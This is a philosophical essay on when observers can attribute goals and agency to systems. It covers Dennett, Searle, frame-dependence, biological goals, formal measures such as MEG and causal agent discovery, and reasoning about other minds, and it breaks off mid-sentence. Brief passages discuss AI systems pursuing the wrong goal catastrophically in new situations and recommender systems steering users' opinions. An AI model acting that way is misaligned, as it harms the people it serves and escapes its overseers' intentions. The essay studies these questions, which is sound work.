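| Computational | What task does it perform? | Multiplying two numbers |
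| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | It converts the numbers to binary and adds repeatedly |
| Hardware | What carries out the steps? | Electronic circuits |

Marr's levels resemble Dennett's stances, but they aren't the same. The computational level states what task a system performs, and we can say that a machine multiplies without supposing that it wants to get the right answer.

Which level is most useful depends on what we want to know. When a car approaches a red light, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross assumes that the driver has seen the light and doesn't want to hit anyone. This is an intentional prediction, and usually a good one. If the driver goes through the light and hits a lamp post, a mechanic will check the brakes and a doctor may look for signs of a seizure. A court will want to know whether the driver saw the light and was trying to save time, because blame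 depends on what she knew and wanted.

These people are describing one event at different levels, and a discovery at one level can show that a description at another doesn't apply. For example, if the doctor finds that she had a seizure, the court will stop asking what she was trying to achieve when she passed the light.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle thinks that Dennett's approach leaves out the difference between having a goal and merely behaving as if one had it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he compares three statements:

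1. "I am thirsty" describes a real desire to drink. The speaker has it no matter how anyone describes him.
2. "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor. The lawn needs water, but it doesn't want any.
3. "The French words *j'ai grand soif* mean that I am very thirsty" is literally true, but the words have this meaning only because French speakers use them that way.

Searle distinguishes *intrinsic*, *as-if* and *derived* intentionality. In his view, people and some animals have intrinsic intentionality as part of their biology. A thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature has only as-if intentionality, like a lawn described as "thirsty".

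His main argument is that without this distinction everything has a mind. If we drop a stone, we could say it wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows the rule s = ½gt² to get there. The compression test gives Dennett a reasonable reply. Once we know the rule, mentioning what the stone wants makes the description longer without predicting anything new, so the stone fails the test for the same reason as the lectern.

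Searle's other example is harder to dismiss in this way. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and credits it with a "highly developed decision making ability". Talk of decisions may well be a convenient summary of how the gut adjusts to different foods. Searle finds it absurd to think the gut decides in the same sense as a person. Dennett treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree, though an enormous one, and he could say the same about the gut and a person.

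Dennett and Searle disagree most clearly about two systems that behave identically. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Searle thinks one of the two systems could have them while the other doesn't. He is sure that his dog has a mind, partly because of how it behaves and partly because he can see that it has eyes, ears and skin, which he takes to play much the same causal role in the dog as in him. This reasoning works less well for creatures less like us, and he admits he doesn't know what to say about grasshoppers and fleas.

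Searle extends his criticism to the idea that the brain is a computer. He argues that nothing is a computer until someone interprets its physical states as symbols. In his example, the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so under some description the wall is running WordStar. Many cognitive scientists hope to explain thinking by the programs the brain runs. If Searle is right, those programs are observer-relative too.

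He accepts that a stricter definition of computation, one that requires the right causal relations between states, would probably exclude the wall. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test for patterns in general, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has it in a strong sense, a short program can do the interpreting. For a real computer, a brief rule that matches voltages to digits would be enough. For the wall, the program would presumably have to list molecular movements one by one, so the pattern would come from the list rather than from the wall.

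Searle would object that finding a pattern is different from finding a computation. A rock shaped exactly like a chair doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it as one. He also denies that shared patterns explain how a thing works. A word processor can reproduce what a typewriter does, but we don't learn how typewriters work by studying word processors.

That is fair if we are asking about the mechanism, but we may be asking something else. Dennett imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York, and the same sign in Tokyo. To predict how many people it will attract, we would do better to know whether passers-by will understand it than what colour the letters are. The sign attracts people by giving them a belief, and a description that left out beliefs would make this hard to see.

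### Four prior choices

Searle accepts that a thermostat's goals depend on the observer, but denies that a person's do. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make no exception for people in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each of these conditions first requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

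| Condition | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system and what to its surroundings |
| Source of action | Which variables to include when tracing causes |
| Goal | What separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one |
| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the first choice with a stick, which we can treat as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The second choice arises when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. The cause seems to lie in the ball and its operator, though we could also describe falling over as something the wall does. Abel and colleagues cite work on causal tests for agents, where the result depends on which variables the model includes.

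For the third choice, they use a broken thermostat whose output sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. We can still say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20. We can even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a principle that we can't get from the behaviour. They connect this with the finding that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

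A working thermostat illustrates the fourth. It adapts in the sense that it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. But it always follows the same rule, so in another sense it never adapts. A thermostat that learned when the household gets up would adapt in both senses.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof, though they think someone could. The four parts of the argument also differ in strength. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that moving the boundary only switches to a different system, such as from a person to a person with a stick, and reply that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary condition alone. On the source of action, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers in some cases.

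The argument about goals is the most open to doubt, because it relies on results about what an observer can infer from behaviour. Nagel rejected one theory of goal-directedness partly because nobody can see the inner program it refers to. Okasha replies that what makes something goal-directed is a different question from how we can tell. If having a goal means having an inner state that represents the goal and guides behaviour, then someone who opened up the system might learn things about its goals that they couldn't learn by watching it.

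Abel and colleagues could answer that defining goals by inner states is also a choice. That is true, but nearly everything depends on a frame in that sense. Whether a whale is a fish depends on what we mean by "fish", but if we define fish as animals with gills, the whale's anatomy determines whether it is one.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a reference frame arbitrary, but a description can be relative to something without being arbitrary. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30. Her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and neither is her real speed. Still, anyone can measure both, and someone who says she is moving at 50 relative to the track is wrong. A rule also converts one figure to the other, and observers in both frames agree she is moving 1 metre per second faster than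 the people in their seats.

A property can be relative without depending on an observer. Searle points out that the moon is a satellite only in relation to the earth. It would still be a satellite if nobody had ever looked at it.

Some descriptions of goals differ only in their units, as in Davidson's comparison with temperature, where 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same. For example, if two reward functions differ only by rescaling and shaping, an exact formula converts one into the other, and they predict the same behaviour in a given environment. But no formula converts Brown's account of Ella into Jones's, and they sometimes make different predictions, which is why Dennett thinks Davidson's comparison makes the problem look too easy. Abel and colleagues don't give a rule for converting between their frames either, so the comparison with physics remains an analogy.

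Frames can also be better or worse. Dennett remarks that a sailor off the coast of Maine will do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. The sailor can choose either one, but where the rocks are doesn't depend on that choice. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain, although they say it is unclear which selection principles are defensible. If such a principle works, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary for anyone who wants predictions.

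"It always gives the same output" completely describes what a broken thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. For a working thermostat, the goal at least connects two different actions, turning the heating on and turning it off. For a person who gets to work by car, by train or on foot when it snows, the goal connects so many different actions that we would struggle to predict them without it. These differences exist even if an observer chooses to ignore them.

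In *True Believers*, Dennett also argues that the more complex a system is, the fewer ways there are to interpret its inner states. A simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank. If we add a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it becomes much harder to think of anything else its inner states could be about. Dennett borrows a comparison from McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated decodings that both make sense.

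This comparison works only if the observer keeps assuming that the system is roughly rational. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's method can turn any account of a system's goals into its opposite, however complex the system is. All three explanations of Nina predict her choices perfectly, so we can't use predictive success to decide which is right. Predictive success gives us a reason to treat some systems, but not rocks, as agents, but we may need a normative assumption to say what those agents want.

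### Goals in biology

Biologists often attribute goals to living things that don't plan anything. Okasha asks whether such statements are factual, reflect a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, or are a useful way of thinking. He concludes that it depends on the context.

The first context is the broad class of processes that reliably reach an end point despite disturbances. A tadpole turns into a frog, an injured salamander regrows a leg, and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Okasha doubts philosophers' usual assumption that these processes have something important in common, because their explanations are quite different and understanding one doesn't help with the others. Perhaps we group them together only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. He thinks goal-directedness would be an objective feature of them only if they shared an internal mechanism,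 most plausibly an inner representation of the end state that helps bring it about.

In the second context, researchers who say an animal has a goal mean that its behaviour comes from something like beliefs and desires. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. Carolyn Ristau found that they adjust this display closely to where the predator is and how it moves, and she argues that the bird wants to lead the predator away. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do have goals in this sense, partly because their brains resemble ours and share their evolutionary history.

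The third context is evolutionary explanation. A biologist may say that honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive. The biologist is describing what the behaviour is for. The statement is literally false, since a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a desire. Okasha defends this way of speaking for organisms that have what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that their traits all evolved because they contribute to the organism's survival and reproduction.

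An ant infected with a certain liver fluke lacks this unity. By day it looks for food like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. Okasha says a biologist who treats the ant as a single agent won't understand what it is doing. The climb makes sense once we know the fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Abel and colleagues are right that a biologist has to decide where one agent ends and another begins, but here there is a good reason to count two agents.

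Most organisms have enough unity that treating them as agents is worthwhile. Okasha says that doing so captures "a real pattern in nature" that we would miss by listing the function of each trait separately. This is close to Dennett's view of the stockbroker, except that Okasha accepts that the bee doesn't really want anything.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A pattern can hold in every case an observer has seen and still fail in a new one. Okasha describes the *Portia* spider, which hunts by making long detours around obstacles. Experiments show that it uses a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment according to whether it can see horizontal lines. Its route looks planned, because the spider seems to survey the scene before setting out and keeps going after losing sight of its prey. An observer who credits it with a plan will usually predict its path correctly. But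 if an experimenter arranged the lines to lead away from the prey, that observer would expect the spider to find another way round, while someone who knew the rule would expect it to follow the lines.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem about artificial agents on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He was responding to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that uses Dennett's ideas to explain what an agent is and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is one. Shah mostly agreed with it as an account of the human concept of agency. But he thought it couldn't support arguments that AI is dangerous, because those arguments predict that a system will do something new and catastrophic after people start using it. The usual reason given is that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal.

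Shah argued that if having a goal means only that the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, we need a reason to expect those predictions to remain accurate. The observations that support attributing a goal to the system don't include any situation in which it could cause human extinction. To predict what it would do in such a situation, we need other evidence, such as how the system works inside, how its behaviour has changed as systems have improved, or what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce.

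The reply in the discussion was that we could require an intentional description to predict behaviour correctly in new situations as well as familiar ones. Such a description would probably have to match the real causes of the behaviour fairly closely, and finding it would require assumptions about how the system works. This keeps the intentional stance as a definition of agency but accepts Shah's main point, since we can't tell from the definition which systems will meet the stricter requirement.

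For animals, evolution provides some of the extra evidence. Dennett says that the intentional stance works on people because evolution has designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. That gives us a reason to expect people and mice to keep behaving sensibly in situations like those their ancestors faced, but much less reason to expect it in very different situations. Evolution didn't design computer programs, so we would need some other reason to expect a program to keep behaving sensibly.

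## Can an observer measure how well a goal explains behaviour?

For Dennett, a system has a goal if mentioning the goal helps us predict what the system does. This suggests that we could measure how much it helps, and several groups have tried over the past decade. Some compare how well the goal predicts behaviour with how well a mechanical rule does, and others compare it with chance.

### Devices and agents

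*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. Describing it as a *device* means giving a rule that connects what it senses to what it does next, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Describing it as an *agent* means giving a goal and assuming that the system pursues it fairly well.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, while for a thermostat the two descriptions are about equally simple. The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Stating the network's rule would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. So calling a system an agent in this sense doesn't mean that it makes plans.

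The observer starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and gives each list half of the prior probability. Each entry assigns a probability to the moves that the observer sees. If M_d and M_g are the averages over the two lists, weighted by the prior probability of each entry, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations, and about 280 trillion ways of assigning one of four moves to each. The observer has to learn the device's rule while watching. It gives each move a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation comes up, and the next time it gives 2/5 to the move it saw. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.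 An agent takes a shortest path to its balloon, apart from random mistakes at a rate the observer doesn't know.

The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each list assigns to the whole path, so lower is better. A score lower by 1 means that the list makes the path about 2.7 times as probable. Guessing every move at random would score 1.39 per step.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
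|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the agent explanation is more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The agent explanation is also more probable when the triangle takes the roundabout path, because that balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there.

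The random path shows a weakness of the method. Both explanations do slightly worse than guessing, which would have a loss of 138.6, yet Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. Because the observer has only two lists and must divide all the probability between them, the observer can learn which explanation is better but not whether either is any good.

The wall-following triangle might seem to want to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once we see that a simple rule produces its path. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the scores don't compare that goal with the rule.

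The choice of hypotheses matters most when the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another before reaching it. The device explanation scores 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal scores 92.1, and an agent that can change its goal on the way scores 30.3. An observer who considers only agents with fixed goals will therefore conclude that the triangle is a device, while one who allows for changes of goal will conclude just as confidently that it is an agent.

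These observers disagree even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly. The one who allows for changes of goal considers more possibilities and has the better case, because that observer predicts the path far better than the other can with either list. Allowing for changes also worsens the predictions only slightly when none occur, by at most about 3.3 over 25 steps.

However, an observer can't avoid choosing a list of devices by including every possible one. Suppose the list contains every computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of these programs plan how to reach a goal, so every agent is also on the list of devices. Describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planning program, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, which would make devices that plan less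 probable.

### Comparing a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. MEG does not use a list of devices.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

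1. Choose the variables and say what causes what. Here, the position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
3. Work out how a mouse with this utility function might behave at every level of competence. For each average utility that it could achieve, take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
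4. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
5. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

*Entropy* is a measure of randomness. Choosing the most random policy in step 3 avoids attributing to the mouse any habits that its level of success doesn't require. For a single decision, the result is the familiar noisy agent, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Here β can also be negative, which means that the agent tends to avoid what the utility function recommends. In symbols, the measure is

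MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where d is what the mouse does, s is what it knows when it acts, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

The model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is about 0.69. The average log probability of the real mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

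MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If we double every utility, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same. With β fixed at 1, as in some related methods, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always gets the cheese look more goal-directed, and one that goes towards it 80% of the time look less goal-directed.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely as consistently getting it. They mention that one could give a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

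The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. Ten choices like this one allow a score of up to 6.9, so a high score may mean only that the observer has seen a lot of behaviour. The score measures the total evidence that the mouse pursues the goal, not how much the mouse wants the cheese.

Suppose the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for cheese as for hunger, if we allow any utility function over each variable. They see this as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a distant goal by looking at nearby effects. But it also means we can't use the score to show that the mouse cares about its hunger rather than cheese.

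### Walking near a cliff

When the utility function is unknown, the observer can try many and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff between them. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square up, towards the cliff.

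In the first experiment, an agent's behaviour was made increasingly random. With the known utility function, the agent scored 2.4 when it acted at random 10% of the time and 0.2 when it did so half the time. With an unknown utility function, these scores were 26.1 and 2.9. When the agent acted at random 90% of the time, its score was close to zero in both cases.

They then made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares, and tested an agent that behaved optimally each time.

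| Squares in the goal | Known utility function | Unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is larger, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This is why the known-utility score falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better. So although the agent is behaving optimally for a goal of four squares, a narrower goal explains what it does better.

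In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, although it should be at least as high if the search includes the true utility function. The search can stop before finding the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

The score drops surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 for a perfect agent to 2.4 for one that acts at random 10% of the time. This may be because agents in the model make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent is as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system that is usually competent can get a low score because of the kind of mistakes it makes.

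### Choosing what to measure

In CliffWorld, the utility functions depend on which square the agent occupies. If they could depend on its actions instead, any agent that never acts at random would get the maximum score, because we could say that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. An observer who considers too few goals can also get a score that is too low. A mouse looking for warmth may score close to zero if we measure only its goal-directedness towards cheese.

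MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. The score also applies only to situations where the observer has seen the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because it may take them to different parts of the environment.

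### Changing what actions do

A fixed reaction that happens to lead a mouse to the cheese gets the same MEG score as a plan that does so. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

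They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse is in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3.

Suppose the experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Heading left now gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese should start heading left once it has had enough trials to notice the change, while a mouse that heads right out of habit will keep heading right.

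The full procedure changes one feature of the environment at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. It includes two further tests:

- The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
- The experimenter removes all the effects of the mouse's choice. If its movements still change when the cheese moves, they aren't a decision aimed at getting the cheese.

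Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five demanding assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. For example, agents must act optimally in every situation the experimenter creates and always choose the same way when two options are equally good. A real mouse that wants cheese may fail the test because it never works out what has happened to the ice.

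The thermostat's result depends on what we count as part of the system. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually fails once training is over, although the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that made them.

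The test can also expose goals that a designer overlooked. Some researchers worry that recommender systems will push people towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. One proposal is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. But if the model is built from data on how people's clicks changed after earlier recommendations, a change in how people respond will change the model, and so what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

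MacDermott and colleagues, who were inspired by this work, object that the test depends on how we write down the problem. We can model the cheese's position as an ordinary variable, which the mouse sees on each trial, or as a feature of the environment that the experimenter changes between series of trials. The test finds an agent only when the model includes features of the second kind, even if the two models describe essentially the same mouse. It also gives only a yes or no answer. But they acknowledge that the test, unlike their own measure, provides information about changed circumstances, and suggest that combining the two might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

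Kenton and colleagues point out that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the procedure will identify the position as the goal. This is an example of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe.

### Acting as if

Other researchers ask when we can consistently treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether it is one. One example is *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) They start with a proposed interpretation of a machine, in which each internal state represents certain beliefs about its surroundings. They then check whether the machine's states change as those beliefs should when new information arrives, and whether the machine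 always does what is best given its beliefs and goal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only outward behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They combine a system's beliefs and goal into a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes registers a success. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding there at least once. The imagined environment may be nothing like the real one, since the system may have false beliefs about its environment.

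This permits many interpretations. Every system has at least one, because any behaviour is optimal if the system succeeds whatever it does. And if a system never acts at random, there is a teleo-environment in which its actual behaviour is the *only* optimal one. We can suppose that the system believes any other action would ruin its chances forever. For example, we could interpret a stone as believing that it must lie perfectly still, much like Dennett's lectern.

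McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by their behaviour. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say it calls into question whether Orseau and colleagues' approach can work even in principle. But Orseau and colleagues compare how probable the interpretations make the behaviour, without claiming that devices have no interpretation as agents. An observer who considers only four balloons has already excluded the stone's strange belief. The theorem shows how much the result of the comparison depends on those prior choices.

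McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that taking account of an agent's limited memory and computing power would help, but they have only begun to study this.

Their framework also gives an example of how beliefs and goals can be exchanged. Suppose a lost hiker needs to get one message to the rescue service. She has sent it from where she stands and thinks there is a 90% chance that she has a signal there. If she does, the message has arrived and sending another would achieve nothing, so she plans for the case where she doesn't and climbs to the ridge to try again.

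One observer might say the climber is certain there is no signal where she was standing. Another might say she thinks there probably is one, but knows that a second message would be useless. Both accounts explain the climb. McGregor and colleagues prove that an account like the first is always available in their framework if the agent has no limits on its memory or computing power. We can update the beliefs we attribute to the agent by Bayes' rule, provided we also treat it as having learned that it hasn't succeeded yet. They call this "value-laden filtering", because the goal affects which beliefs we attribute.

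Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that behaviour alone can't establish agency. They propose that an agent must also be able to change how it processes information as a result of its activity, which an ordinary thermostat can't do. This condition excludes the stone, but an observer has to look inside a system to apply it.

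### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would accept much of this, since they say that the score depends on the chosen variables. But once two observers agree on the variables and the utility function, the first mouse's score of 0.19 isn't a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show how much such agreement can settle, and some are much harder to answer than others.

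In the first, there is no cheese in the grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue it. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MEG avoids this result because, when every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy in step 3 is the completely random one. That policy predicts no better than guessing, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the score is zero but reply that no behaviour could score higher in this grid, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal of getting cheese.

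They are right about that, and MEG has a more serious problem. A hungry mouse that searches every corner for cheese will also score zero, because MEG uses the real environment and not the one the mouse believes in. Kenton and colleagues' experimenter could put some cheese in the grid and see whether the mouse responds. McGregor and colleagues could attribute to the mouse a belief that there is cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly judges a language model agent's behaviour against the agent's own beliefs as well as the facts.

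The second example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will reach whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard aren't sure that MEG can deal with this. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about goals that a system can't affect applies when there is no causal path from the system's actions to the goal, but here each of the mouse's moves leads to a different state with the same utility. However, MEG is zero by definition whenever all policies have the same expected utility, whether or not there is a causal path. The score might be higher if the mouse could affect when it falls in and the utility function depended on the timing, but that would be a different goal.

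Deciding how finely to specify a goal is harder. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or anything that would relieve its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another condition to a goal, such as wanting to win a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just wanting to win.

An observer can only partly answer this with the measures. If two goals would lead to different behaviour, an experimenter can create a situation in which they conflict, for example by replacing the cheese with a different kind, and then use MEG to see which goal predicts better. But the observer has to think of the alternative goals first, and there are endlessly many. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation, no behavioural measure can distinguish them. McGregor and colleagues describe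 a similar limit for beliefs. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having formed the belief that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although both beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances.

The last example adds a second mouse, and each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other must decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that because each decision depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculations fail. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but they require assumptions about what the mice know, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

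We can avoid the loop by having the mice move at the same moment. Neither can then respond to the other's current move, and over several turns each can respond only to earlier ones. We could then calculate MEG for one mouse by treating the second as part of its environment, which works if the second mouse follows a fixed policy. If the second mouse would change its policy in response to the first, we need to know how, and the difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard describe returns.

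Kenton and colleagues' procedure allows for several agents that respond to one another's policies, but it assumes that each does the best it can given what the others do. This rules out a mouse that misjudges its rival. When two agents share a utility function, the procedure also assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so two mice working together to find the cheese would count as one agent.

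## Can one's own mind serve as a guide to another's?

The formal measures of goal-directedness all require an observer to write down a model of the agent. People rarely do this for one another. If we see a stranger running with a suitcase, we imagine what would make us run like that and guess that he is late for a train. Using our own minds as the model saves a lot of work, but it succeeds only if the other mind is enough like ours.

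### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of using one's own mind as a guide to another's in 1865. A carpenter who hits her thumb notices the blow, then the pain, then her own cry. When her apprentice hits his thumb, she observes only the blow and the cry. She infers the pain because he has a body like hers and behaves as she does when she is in pain. Mill was writing about feelings, but the same reasoning applies to goals. If she reaches for a plaster to stop the bleeding, she can infer that he has the same goal when he reaches for one.

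The usual objection is that she is generalising from a single case, because the thousands of pains she has felt were all her own. She also can't check her conclusion directly, whereas someone who infers fire from smoke can go and look.

A single case is sometimes enough, however. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper can rely on the figure for the next sample, because there is good reason to think that all copper is alike in the ways that matter. Someone who has seen one white swan has no such reason, and so knows little about the colour of other swans. The carpenter does have reasons to think that other people's minds are like hers, such as the similarity of human brains and their common ancestry, but she didn't learn them by introspection.

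Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, add that similar behaviour supports the analogy only if it plausibly has a similar cause. If Mill had believed that a hidden puppeteer was producing other people's behaviour, he could have inferred nothing about their feelings from it. They apply this point to consciousness in AI systems, whose conversation resembles ours because people designed them to imitate it.

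### A sample of one

In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated that 62% of others would agree too, while those who refused estimated 33%. The researchers called this the *false consensus effect*.

Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that the two groups could disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a student has no idea what share of students would agree, and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. If she then learns that k out of n students agree, Bayes' rule gives her a best estimate of

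(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If she knows only that she would agree herself, k and n are both 1 and the estimate is 2/3. If she would refuse, it is 1/3. Both figures are very close to what the students said.

But her own choice should count for no more than anyone else's. If she asks ten other students and only two agree, her estimate should fall to 4/13, or 31%, compared with 25% if she leaves herself out. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people keep giving their own choice extra weight even when they have information about others.

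The calculation treats the student as a random draw from the group she is making estimates about. This is reasonable if the group is students at her university, but not if it includes spiders or Martians.

### Simulation and theory

The philosopher Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 that people predict one another by *simulation*, and Alvin Goldman became the best-known defender of the idea. Suppose we see a man waiting for a late bus and want to predict what he will do:

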